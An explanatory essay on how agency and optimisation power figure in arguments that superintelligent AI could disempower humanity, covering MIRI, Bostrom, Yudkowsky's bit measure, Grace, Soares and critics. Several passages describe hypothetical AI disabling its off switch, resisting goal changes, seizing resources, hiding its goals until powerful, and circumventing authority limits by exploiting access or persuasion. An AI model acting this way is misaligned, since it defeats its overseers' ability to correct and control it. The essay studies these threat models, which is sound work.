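# Agency and optimisation power in arguments that superintelligent AI is dangerous

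## What agency and optimisation power mean in the case for AI catastrophe

Some AI researchers and philosophers argue that artificial intelligence more capable than people could kill humanity or permanently take control of its future. The danger they describe comes from AI systems that pursue goals very effectively, whether or not those systems are conscious or hostile. The argument rests largely on two notions. *Agency* is the degree to which a system is an agent, meaning something that chooses actions in pursuit of some outcome. A person planning a holiday is an agent, unlike a falling rock. *Optimisation power* is a measure of how strongly a system pushes the world towards the outcomes it favours. More exactly, it measures how unlikely an outcome that good, by the system's preferences, would have been without the system.

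Estimates of the danger vary widely. *The Problem*, a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. MIRI wants them to halt work on superintelligent AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2022 that an AI catastrophe by 2070 was more than 10 per cent likely. Some critics doubt that the risk is even that high, as Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) report in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments. These people disagree partly about how much agency and optimisation power a system needs before it is dangerous, and about whether AI systems will come to have that much.

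### The argument in outline

MIRI's version has four steps:

1. AI will come to exceed humans in every capacity that gives power over the world.
2. Systems that capable will pursue goals.
3. The goals will be the wrong ones.
4. A system that pursues wrong goals with superhuman ability will take control of the world from people.

Others divide the same case differently. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, takes the arrival of superhuman AI as given and needs only three parts. Carlsmith uses six premises, one of which is that there will be strong incentives to build such systems.

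The first step concerns *superintelligence*, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific, economic and military ones. MIRI suggests picturing, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. It expects AI to pass the human level rather than settle there, mainly because computers have usually surpassed humans at a task once they could do it at all. In the board game Go, AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. Bales and colleagues point out that this step only requires a system to be extremely good at the particular tasks that bring power, such as developing weapons or making money on the stock market, so it doesn't depend on there being a single quantity called intelligence.

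A *goal*, in the second step, is an outcome that a system's behaviour works to bring about, as a chess program's moves work towards checkmate. Companies want AI that can carry out long projects, and MIRI argues that solving problems over a long time is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Long projects run into obstacles, so a system that finishes them has to keep going and be good at finding ways round what blocks it.

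A system is *misaligned* when its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI player for a boat-racing video game. Its developers rewarded it for points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning, but the trained system steered the boat in circles to collect points indefinitely. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is fine. Another player, trained to gather apples and avoid monsters, kept collecting shields even where there were no monsters. MIRI expects the same kind of failure in superintelligence because developers train neural networks without designing their inner workings and have no way to check which goals training has produced. Misalignment can be harmless, though. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that a system which valued green tea slightly too much would count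 as misaligned, so the argument for catastrophe needs a much worse mismatch than the definition requires.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks we can't rely on a superintelligence to see that its goal is foolish. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, and argues that almost any level of it could be combined with almost any final goal. His examples of such goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever.

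In the fourth step, such goals are dangerous because of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to find the same means useful. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this to driving, where nearly everyone has to stop for fuel, whatever their destination. A machine that calculates digits of pi can calculate more of them if it has more computers and nobody switches it off. People use land and energy that could be used for computers, and they can switch the machine off. They could also build a rival superintelligence with another goal, which MIRI counts as a reason for the first one to get rid of people.

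### Where the argument depends on degree

The second step concerns how much like an agent the system is, and the fourth concerns how strongly it pushes the world towards an outcome. Both are matters of degree, and Carlsmith's first premise combines them in the phrase "relevantly powerful and agentic".

Grace illustrates the scale of agency with machines that control the temperature of a room. An ordinary thermostat is at the bottom of the scale. A thermostat that also opens and closes the windows is further up. A system very far up the scale takes every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire.

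The *utility maximiser* is at the top of Grace's scale. A *utility function* gives every possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers across its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and a utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a theorem-proving machine gets one point of utility per theorem. A plan that is sure to yield three theorems has an expected utility of 3, and a plan with an even chance of ten theorems or none has 5, so the machine chooses the second. A 20 per cent chance that somebody switches the machine off before it starts would lower the second plan's expected utility to 4. If the machine can disable the switch using computing time that would have produced half a theorem, the expected utility is 4.5, so it disables the switch. It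 does this even though its utility function gives no points for survival. This illustrates Bostrom's argument that an agent whose goal lies in the future has a reason to keep existing, even if it does not value its own existence.

For strength, the usual measure comes from Yudkowsky, who proposed in *Optimization* (2008) to count how small a target a process can hit among all the things that might have happened. The unit is the bit, and each bit halves the probability: a process that exerts 20 bits can bring about something that chance would produce about once in a million tries. (Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* uses "optimization power" for something else, the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving AI systems.)

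### Thermostats, natural selection and chess engines

Agency and optimisation power are different properties, and systems other than people can have one without much of the other. The two are easy to confuse because the people who are best at getting what they want also tend to plan a lot.

A thermostat has a sensor, a heater and a rule for turning the heater on when the room falls below the setting. In a thin sense it has a goal, and it copes with some interference. If somebody opens a window, the heater runs for longer, though the thermostat can't shut the window. But it has very little optimisation power. If the room would otherwise have been equally likely to settle at any of sixteen temperatures, holding it at the chosen one takes only four bits of optimisation.

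Natural selection is the reverse case, a powerful optimisation process with no planner. If someone shuffled the atoms of a rabbit at random, practically none of the results would be alive. Yudkowsky considers natural selection powerful because it produced rabbits all the same, by keeping useful chance mutations over a few billion years. No part of the process represents the rabbit in advance or weighs one course of action against another. Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards for the related reason that it uses vastly more time and material than an engineer does. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski, a researcher who works on the theory of agents, distinguishes selection processes, which try out many candidates and keep the good ones, from controllers such as thermostats and guided missiles. A controller gets only one path through the world and has to make it a good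 one.

A chess engine is a controller with a selection process inside it, because it has to play the actual game well and searches through many possible moves before making each one. Demski thinks that a controller of this kind is clearly agent-like, and suspects that agency requires less than this. MIRI uses the engine Stockfish as its model of goal pursuit. No opponent can persuade Stockfish to go easy, and if an opponent wrecks its plan, it finds another at once. A person playing such an engine can predict that it will win much more confidently than they can predict any of its moves, which Yudkowsky takes as a sign that a process is optimising. Stockfish can only make chess moves, however, so it cannot prevent its owner from closing the program.

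So a chess engine is far more of an agent than natural selection, even though natural selection has changed the planet far more. Strength in one domain, such as chess, also need not carry over to another. This is why Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and does not equate it with a number of bits in a single domain. The argument for catastrophe concerns a system with a high degree of agency, optimisation power and generality, which plans as Stockfish does but can act on the whole world.

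Writers disagree about whether an AI must be high on every count to be dangerous. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky calls the notion of a powerful optimisation process "necessary and sufficient" for discussing AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale, which leaves agency no separate role. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) treat agency as one of several capabilities. They argue that it is not risky in itself but becomes dangerous when combined with others, such as skill at deception.

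### How much is enough

The ordinary use of "agent" does not show where the danger starts. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition of an AI agent, and the leading companies do not share one. OpenAI defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools.

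Some AI products already meet published criteria for agency. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers widely used products that work with little supervision, act directly on computers through tools, adapt to new tasks, and pursue high-level objectives, such as "make money", by breaking them into smaller ones. In practice, a system had to be able to take a high-level task without step-by-step instructions and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. Thirty products qualified by the end of 2025, including Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, and only four had safety evaluations specific to the agent. If the dangerous level of agency is anywhere near this threshold, companies have been selling systems that approach it for some time, and the main reason these products are not catastrophic is that they are not powerful enough.

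If only AI systems close to a utility maximiser are dangerous, the case for catastrophe also requires a reason to expect AI systems to get that close. Grace notes that exact utility maximisation takes more computation than any physical system can perform, so every real system, including a person, falls short of it. She considers it an empirical question how far short a system can fall and still cause disaster.

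Instrumental convergence alone does not supply that reason. Bostrom argues that because certain means are useful for many goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad separates these two claims and adds that catastrophe requires a stronger one, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, analyses the thesis using formal decision theory and finds that it contains some truth but is often little help in predicting what an agent will do, because without knowing the agent's goals one cannot always rank its options by how much power they give. The thesis predicts more about agents with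 a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If Tarsney is right, greater strength makes an agent more likely to try to take control, as well as more likely to succeed.

Writers take five positions on which property makes AI dangerous. In his early essays, Yudkowsky argues that it is how powerfully something steers towards outcomes, whatever sort of thing it is. Soares argues that a system able to carry out long, hard tasks already "wants" things in the only sense that matters, since it reliably reaches an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Carlsmith divides dangerous agency into separate conditions, such as planning with a model of the world, and a system might meet some without meeting others. The engineer Eric Drexler holds that people can build highly advanced AI that has no goals in the relevant sense, and would be wise to do so. The fifth position is that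 calling a system an agent is a way of describing it, and that the description is good to the extent that talk of goals predicts the system's behaviour better than talk of its mechanism.

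## The view that danger grows with how strongly a system steers outcomes

Yudkowsky's early position is that conflicts between agents are contests over steering, which means pushing the world towards a narrow set of outcomes and continuing to push against resistance. This view needs no theory of what goes on inside an agent. In his example, an asteroid heading for Earth could do far more damage than a tiger, but it does not steer. If people spot it early and nudge it off course, even by painting part of it black so that sunlight pushes on it differently, it will not nudge itself back. A tiger follows its prey when the prey runs, and waits under the tree when the prey climbs. But it cannot learn to deal with poisoned meat or a tank. The fear about superintelligence is that it would use methods against people that they similarly could not learn to deal with.

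On this view, we can call an AI system dangerous without settling whether it really plans or wants anything. It is enough that the system can bring about a narrow range of outcomes despite what people do, and that those outcomes leave no room for people. The view still requires a way to compare how strongly different systems steer outcomes, and a reason to think that strong steering brings power over human affairs.

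### How the measure works

Yudkowsky's calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power* has two inputs. One is a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst by the system's own standards. The other is a *reference distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system had not acted. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Find where the outcome that actually happened comes in the ranking.
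2. Add up the reference probabilities of that outcome and of every outcome at least as good.
3. Divide 1 by this total and take the logarithm to base 2.

If x is the outcome and P is the reference distribution, the optimisation power in bits is

$$OP(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)}$$

Suppose a room has ten light switches and a machine's goal is to have them all on. If all 1,024 possible settings are equally likely without the machine, the probability of all ten being on is 1/1,024, and the machine exerts 10 bits of optimisation power by turning them all on. Now suppose that each switch is on by default with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all ten are on is then 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the same result takes only about 1.5 bits. The final state is the same in both cases, but in the second it was much more likely without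 the machine.

A system that only partly succeeds still exerts some optimisation power. Suppose the switches are again equally likely to be on or off, and the machine prefers more switches on to fewer but gets only nine on. Eleven of the 1,024 settings are at least that good, so the machine exerts about 6.5 bits. Turning on the tenth switch would have added about 3.5 more, because only one of those 11 settings has every switch on.

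Bits from independent tasks add up, so a machine that turns on all the switches in two such rooms exerts 20 bits. The logarithm also makes very large numbers manageable. Yudkowsky notes, for example, that someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

He does not expect anyone to calculate exact figures for most real problems. He treats the measure as an ideal that practical methods can approximate, much as real planners approximate maximising expected utility. People who write that a superintelligence would have enormous optimisation power are therefore making a rough comparison, and no one has measured the quantity.

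### From optimisation power to intelligence

Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" adds two conditions to optimisation power.

*Cross-domain* means that the system can steer many kinds of thing. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, steered chess positions very strongly but could steer nothing else. If the rules had let Kasparov win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. That would have taken far less optimisation than Deep Blue's search through hundreds of millions of moves a second, but Deep Blue could not have foreseen or resisted it. A system that is strong in one domain can therefore lose to much weaker optimisation in another. Breadth thus matters at least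 as much as the number of bits in the argument about catastrophe.

*Efficient* means that the system achieves a lot with the resources it has. Natural selection produced both the bee and the beaver, so it works across many domains, but it is not efficient.

Yudkowsky first suggested measuring efficiency by dividing the bits by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this makes little sense, because a result depends on several inputs that contribute in different ways. He proposed using a production function instead, which relates an output to each of its inputs. Yudkowsky agreed that the division was naive. Suppose one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but results worth 80 bits are about a trillion times rarer than results worth 40, so the second mind may be much better designed.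 Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for saying that one mind is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources, which allows some comparisons between minds but does not give each mind a number.

### Bostrom's use of the same term

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses "optimisation power" in an equation for how fast an AI system improves:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

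In Bostrom's equation, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimisation power divided by *recalcitrance*. Optimisation power here is the quality-weighted effort to improve the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each gain takes. If a company doubles its effort and recalcitrance stays the same, the system's intelligence grows twice as fast. The system might also begin to work on improving itself. If that work became the main source of effort and grew in proportion to the system's intelligence, growth would be exponential as long as recalcitrance stayed constant. Bostrom uses the equation to discuss whether going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take decades, months or minutes.

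Yudkowsky's quantity describes a result, while Bostrom's describes an input. A thousand engineers can put a great deal of Bostrom's optimisation power into a system that exerts none of Yudkowsky's until somebody turns it on. The two are not interchangeable in forecasts either. The 2014 post *What is optimization power, formally?* rejects Yudkowsky's definition as a way to identify the pace of AI development, and treats it instead as an account of how to infer from a surprising result that some optimiser was at work.

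### What the number depends on

The example of the ten switches came with a reference distribution. For an AI system that acts on the whole world, somebody has to work out what would have happened without it. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of proposed measures, argues that this is nearly the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so it should count for more in the desert. But to write down a distribution in which desert tacos are rare, one must already know how hard they are to get, which is what the measure was supposed to help find out.

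Another commenter there objects that the measure depends on what the observer knows. Someone who writes an optimisation program and can predict its exact result is not surprised by it, so the program would seem to exert no optimisation power. The usual reply is that the observer should calculate the probabilities as if the optimiser were absent. This works well for a chess engine, which people can imagine unplugging, but less well for a market or an ecosystem, where they first have to decide which part of the world is the optimiser.

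When nobody knows the probabilities, the simplest approach is to list the possible outcomes and treat them as equally likely. The measured optimisation power then depends on the length of the list. Suppose a machine prints whole numbers and prefers smaller ones, so it always prints zero. If it has room for ten digits, zero is one of ten billion possibilities, and the machine exerts about 33 bits of optimisation power. If it has room for twenty digits, the figure doubles to about 66 bits, even though the machine behaves the same way.

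These problems matter less when two systems have the same preferences and face the same situation. The better of two outcomes never scores fewer bits than the worse one, whatever reference distribution one picks. So people can say that one chess engine is a stronger optimiser than another without agreeing on what a random game of chess looks like. The problems matter more when people compare a chess engine with a company, or set a number of bits above which an AI system would be dangerous.

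The number of bits also doesn't measure how difficult a task is. A program of a few lines can print ten million binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1. Only two strings of that length alternate throughout, so the program exerts 9,999,999 bits. Writing a pleasant song as an audio file of the same length exerts fewer bits, because many more than two files would do, yet it takes much more skill. Yudkowsky answers that the first task looks easy because people see the short program at once. Someone trying strings at random would find it harder to produce the alternating digits than a pleasant song. He thinks impressiveness to humans is a more complicated notion, which has to account for how humans search.

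This answer is consistent, but it makes the measure less useful for forecasting what an AI system will be able to do next, which is the use people most want it for. A forecaster needs to know which problems the system can solve and how much effort they take. One comment in *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguishes power, which is visible in the effects a mind has on the world, from effort, which depends on how its search works, and the measure covers only power.

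### One switch

An example in Yudkowsky's essay separates optimisation power from how much is at stake. A single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. If both settings are equally likely, an operation that forces the switch into the right position exerts one bit of optimisation power, compared with ten bits for turning on ten lamps.

He introduced the switch to make a point about physics. Forcing it into a known position removes one bit of disorder from something people care about, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much disorder to appear elsewhere. A photon of waste heat radiated into space is enough, and people don't care what happens to the photon. He argues that optimisation is possible because agents care about some parts of the world much more than others and can move disorder into the parts they don't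 care about.

The example also shows that the score has little to do with effort. Suppose the switch were at the bottom of a guarded mine, so that reaching it took months of brilliant planning. The score would still be one bit, because half the time the world would have been saved with nobody there. Yudkowsky mentions a variant that handles this case better. It scores the plan instead of the outcome, by finding what share of all possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. Very few plans would get anyone to the switch, so this one would score many bits. However, the variant requires a probability distribution over plans, and a utility function as well as a ranking.

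Limiting a system's optimisation power therefore does not limit the harm it can do. If a government asked an AI system whether to launch a nuclear weapon, the yes-or-no answer could improve on a coin toss by at most one bit, but the wrong answer could be catastrophic.

An extra bit of optimisation power doesn't always make a system more dangerous. The claim that danger grows with optimisation power is more defensible when it compares two systems that have the same goal and are in the same situation. The one that steers outcomes more strongly is more likely to achieve the goal, so if the goal is incompatible with human survival, that system is more dangerous. How much more dangerous depends on what it can affect.

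### Attempts to repair the measure

A ranking shows which outcomes a system prefers, but not by how much. Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, all equally likely by default. A system exerts 3 bits of optimisation power if it reaches the best outcome, 2 bits if it reaches the second best, and about 1.4 if it reaches the third best. A system with an even chance of the best or the third best therefore averages about 2.2 bits, and counts as a stronger optimiser than one that is certain to get the second best. That seems wrong if the best outcome is a cure for cancer on Monday, the second best is the same cure on Tuesday, and the third best is no cure at all.

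*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that a ranking alone cannot settle comparisons between systems whose results depend on chance. Converting ranks into bits allows averaging, but the bits then serve as the values of the outcomes, and the best optimiser is the one that maximises that value. The post concludes that this casts doubt on the usefulness of defining optimisation by ranking. It also finds no natural moment at which to measure optimisation. A chess player who sacrifices a queen may be worse off for several moves and then win, so a rule that every step must be an improvement would wrongly exclude good play.

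Using utilities instead of ranks creates a different problem, because a utility function has no natural zero or unit. Its scale is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change what the agent chooses, so it shouldn't change a measure of optimisation power either. Alex Altair, who researches the theory of optimisation, ran into this problem in 2012 when he tried to define optimisation power by how quickly expected utility rises.

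*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to avoid the problem by measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome. It then takes the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The result depends heavily on what the worst outcome is. Suppose there are two equally likely outcomes, worth 0 and 1. All the expected utility above the worst comes from the better outcome, so reaching it scores zero bits. If an impossible outcome worth −1,000 is added to the list, the two real outcomes are worth 1,000 and 1,001 when measured from there. The better one then supplies about half of the total, and reaching it scores about one bit, even though what can actually happen is unchanged. The review also considers a proposal based on work by the researcher John Wentworth, which turns utilities directly into bits. Under that proposal, doubling the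 numbers in a system's utility function doubles its score.

Three months later the same project produced an impossibility result. It set out conditions that a good measure might meet:

- It changes smoothly as the probabilities and utilities change.
- It does not depend on the zero or the unit of the utility function.
- It is zero when the system leaves expected utility unchanged.
- It is higher when the system achieves higher expected utility.
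- The score for a gamble is the average of the scores for its possible results.

Any measure that meets all of these conditions is expected utility with some choice of zero and unit, so it would add little to the utility function. This result doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's measure, which fails several of the conditions. For instance, it usually gives a positive score to pure chance. If nobody touches the ten switches and five happen to be on, the score is about 0.7 bits.

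The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the condition about gambles. His measure starts from the default probabilities and finds the smallest change to them that would have done at least as well in expectation. Changes to the world that the system's goal did not require do not raise its score, however large they are. The measure reflects how much better one outcome is than another, and it doesn't depend on the choice of zero or unit. It still requires someone to supply the default probabilities, and it still leaves out the effort of the search.

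The view can be true even though optimisation power has no good general measure. People knew that some things were hotter than others long before they had thermometers, and a superintelligence that outmanoeuvred every government would plainly be a strong optimiser on any definition. But without a general measure, "more optimisation power" is a firm comparison only within a fixed task. Any claim about how much optimisation power an AI system would need to defeat humanity depends on an argument about society.

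### Whether strong steering amounts to power over society

Hanson raised this problem in a 2008 comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*. He wrote that wealth and power also allow people to achieve unlikely goals, so it was not clear what distinguished them from intelligence as Yudkowsky defined it. For example, someone unintelligent who inherits a fortune can achieve things that a genius without money cannot.

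Yudkowsky replied in an essay the next day that intelligence is how "efficient" a mind is at using its resources, and that wealth is one of those resources. He accepted that resources matter a great deal, and that the richer of two equally intelligent opponents usually wins. He said people could talk directly about optimisation power when they meant raw impact on the world.

This keeps raw impact separate from intelligence, but it leaves a gap in the argument for catastrophe. The danger comes from raw impact, while the prediction that AI will overtake humans is mainly about intelligence. A new AI system may have no money, property or legal rights. To threaten humanity, it would have to use its intelligence to acquire these things or find a way to manage without them.

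In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case on the distinction between an AI system's capability and its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, says that their main disagreement with people who fear superintelligence is over whether greater capability inevitably leads to greater power. Those who fear superintelligence assume that it does, so they concentrate on keeping control of powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume this, and they look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation, which affect how much power a capable system gets. For example, a bank can have an AI system assess loans without letting it move any money.

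In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give a longer list of what a system's effective power depends on: cognitive ability, autonomy, access to resources, the authority people delegate to it, its coordination with other systems, and the controls around it. They offer no formula for combining these factors, and they note that increasing one need not increase the risk. Their account helps explain why a high test score is weak evidence of danger on its own, since the same model has different effects when it answers single questions than when it works continuously with tools and memory.

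They also point out that a system may get round a formal limit on its authority by using technical access it has no permission to use, or by influencing a person who does have permission. This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal because skills such as hacking and persuasion are themselves capabilities, so restrictions that hold against a weak system may fail against a stronger one. The distinction between capability and power therefore helps identify where to put safeguards, but the safeguards still have to withstand the system's capabilities.

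Other critics doubt that people will keep the safeguards in place. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* expects the pursuit of profit and the race between the United States and China to overcome many of the obstacles to the spread of AI. If so, a system might not need to seize power, because companies and governments would give it power to gain an advantage. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes a different part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. A slow start would give institutions time to adapt, but it would not guarantee that they could control the AI that eventually arrived.

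#### Individuals and societies

Grace questions whether intelligence gave humans their power. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his advantage to other people's accumulated discoveries and to institutions that let huge numbers of people coordinate. If an individual's intelligence contributes so little, then an AI system somewhat more intelligent than any person should not be able to outdo a whole society. Even with the exceptional mathematician John von Neumann working on it, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs.

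Differences between living people also suggest that greater intelligence brings a useful advantage but not control over others. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She adds that elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them.

This evidence is strongest against the idea that a single, slightly superhuman system could quickly take over the world, and much weaker against the idea that a large population of such systems could. An AI system can learn from much of what humans have written, and Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and at coordinating. She thinks AI systems that together matched a million present-day civilisations could probably take over. MIRI's small nation of sped-up scientists lies between these cases. Much of the disagreement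 is therefore about how many systems there will be, how fast they will run, and whether they will work together against people.

Yudkowsky doubts that a large number of weaker minds can always match a stronger one. His 2013 paper on the growth of machine intelligence discusses a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet. The game is a good reason to reject a simple rule that many weaker minds add up to a stronger one. But a chess move is hard to divide among thousands of people, while much of the work of building a bomb or running an economy is easy to divide, and the game doesn't show which kind of task a struggle for control would resemble.

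The same paper gives a reason to expect a small advantage to grow. In *New report*, his announcement of the paper, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment. A system could use its intelligence to obtain more computing power or improve its own methods, then use the gains to make further improvements. Its progress would slow if each round of improvement were harder than the last, but if each round made the next easier, the system could go from slightly superhuman to far beyond human ability. Grace replies that a feedback loop can run at any speed, and that one already exists because current technology helps people invent better technology.

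*Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that diminishing returns to computing power need not keep AI weak, partly because small advantages in intelligence can bring disproportionate rewards. For example, a player with a 55 per cent chance of winning each game, with no draws, will win a match of 1,001 games more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But a small advantage helps this much only if skill affects the outcome and the contest is long enough for skill to outweigh luck. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that no amount of intelligence can beat a fair roulette wheel, while blackjack leaves a little room for skill and chess leaves a lot. Politics and war presumably fall somewhere between roulette and chess, and nobody knows how far a superhuman mind could steer them.

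#### Humans with machines

Grace also thinks that AI agents should be compared with humans who use the best available non-agentic machines, rather than with unaided humans. An AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who could use an image generator. If people continually have tools with the same abilities as the agents, the agents may never gain an overwhelming lead.

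She sees three possible advantages for the agent. It may be impossible to build some abilities into a tool without also producing an agent. An agent can keep the final goal in view at every stage of a project, whereas a tool handles only its own part. And an ability inside one's own mind is quicker to use than a separate device, which is why people who are good at mental arithmetic use it more often than others use calculators. This last advantage matters a lot for brief, frequent tasks but much less for a large financial decision or a scientific project, where consulting a machine takes a tiny part of the total time.

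The agents that companies now sell partly support Grace's view. Many use language models that people can also consult directly, so a person can draw on much the same knowledge and reasoning as an agent. The agent's advantage is that it can work without waiting for anyone. A person who checks every step works at human speed and can supervise only a few projects at once, while a company can run thousands of copies of an agent in parallel. Grace expects agents to do best where circumstances change quickly, and a conflict with an AI system could be such a case.

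Grace argues that AI agents would make poor employees as long as nobody can verify their goals, so an employer has reason to prefer a slightly less capable combination of people and tools. The preference weakens as the agents' lead in capability grows. It also depends on employers recognising the risk, and an agent that hid its goals well would look like a good employee until it had enough power to stop hiding them.

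## The view that great capability brings wanting with it

Soares, the president of MIRI, argues that people cannot build the most useful kinds of AI without building something that behaves as if it had desires. If he is right, a system able to run a ten-year engineering project would pursue goals whether or not anyone meant it to.

By 2023, chatbots had become very capable without seeming to want much. Some people took this as evidence against earlier warnings about AI agents and asked when the people who gave those warnings would change their minds. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, replied that the chatbots were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects or a long series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. He considers their weakness at long tasks and their apparent lack of wants "more-or-less the same fact".

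### The argument from obstacles

Plans for long tasks go wrong because the world is large and surprising, and the planner sees little of it. Suppose an AI system has to get a bridge built, but a supplier goes bankrupt, the ground turns out to be softer than the survey suggested, and the council changes its rules. To finish, the system has to work out how to get past each setback, including those nobody foresaw, and keep working towards the bridge rather than switching to another aim.

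Soares calls this pattern wanting "in the behaviorist sense". An AI wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. The definition covers only behaviour, and Soares makes no claim about whether anything inside the AI resembles human desire. It follows almost immediately from this definition that an AI which is good at long tasks wants things. Soares says this seems to him nearly a tautology, and that AI which succeeded at long tasks without wanting more would be a contradiction or "an extreme surprise".

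He illustrates the definition with a blender, an example borrowed from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might well start talking about its goals, even without knowing how it worked, because it would have overcome the wrong fruit, an empty jug and a lack of power to reach the same result.

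Chess programs already do this on a small scale, since they can steer the board from a vast number of positions to checkmate. Soares uses the example to show that wanting comes in degrees. A game of chess takes more foresight than some tasks and much less than building a company. His argument therefore requires only that wanting increases with skill at long tasks, not that a system is anything close to a utility maximiser.

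He also points to human beings, who found new ways to eat whenever they had hunted an animal to extinction. He thinks it is no accident that creatures able to do this have desires, although he expects the details of human emotion to be peculiar to humans. This is fairly weak evidence about AI, because evolution produced planning and desire together in people, and we can't tell from the human case whether a system with a different origin would have one without the other.

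A later review of the essay explains its main insight by comparing investors with people worried about AI. Investors are disappointed that language models don't pursue long-term goals by themselves, because they would like an AI that could found and run a company as well as Jeff Bezos, while people worried about AI are relieved. Progress towards the AI that investors want is therefore bad news for people worried about AI. The reviewer finds this insight important but not new, and adds that nothing in the essay proves that humanity is doomed.

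### What the AI would want

Soares also claims that an AI trained to achieve some target has to want something, but not necessarily the target. He says he gives even less argument for this claim than for the first.

Soares draws an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for how well they spread their genes. People wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them, and in ancestral conditions pursuing these things led to many descendants. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that they were trying to spread their genes, but people later invented birth control. Soares expects an AI to end up with a similar mix of wants that went along with success in training. MIRI gives the example of people's taste for sweet and fatty food, which guided them to nutritious food until technology produced junk food.

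The first claim alone would describe a very persistent assistant. If the second is also true, the assistant would pursue a goal nobody chose, and a person who tried to shut it down would be an obstacle. MIRI imagines an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. So is a person who tries to change the AI's goal, because with a different goal it would stop pushing the ball.

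A want that differs from the intended one does not have to produce this conflict. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues against Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the cases that matter. An AI might care about something strange and still stop when told to. If Soares's second claim is right, a mismatch is likely, but he needs a further argument that it would appear where it could do serious harm.

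### The book and its online supplement

Yudkowsky and Soares restate the view in "Learning to Want", the third chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things "will tend to cause the AIs to want things". This claim is more cautious than saying that a highly capable AI that wants nothing is a contradiction. They again use "want" to describe only how an AI behaves.

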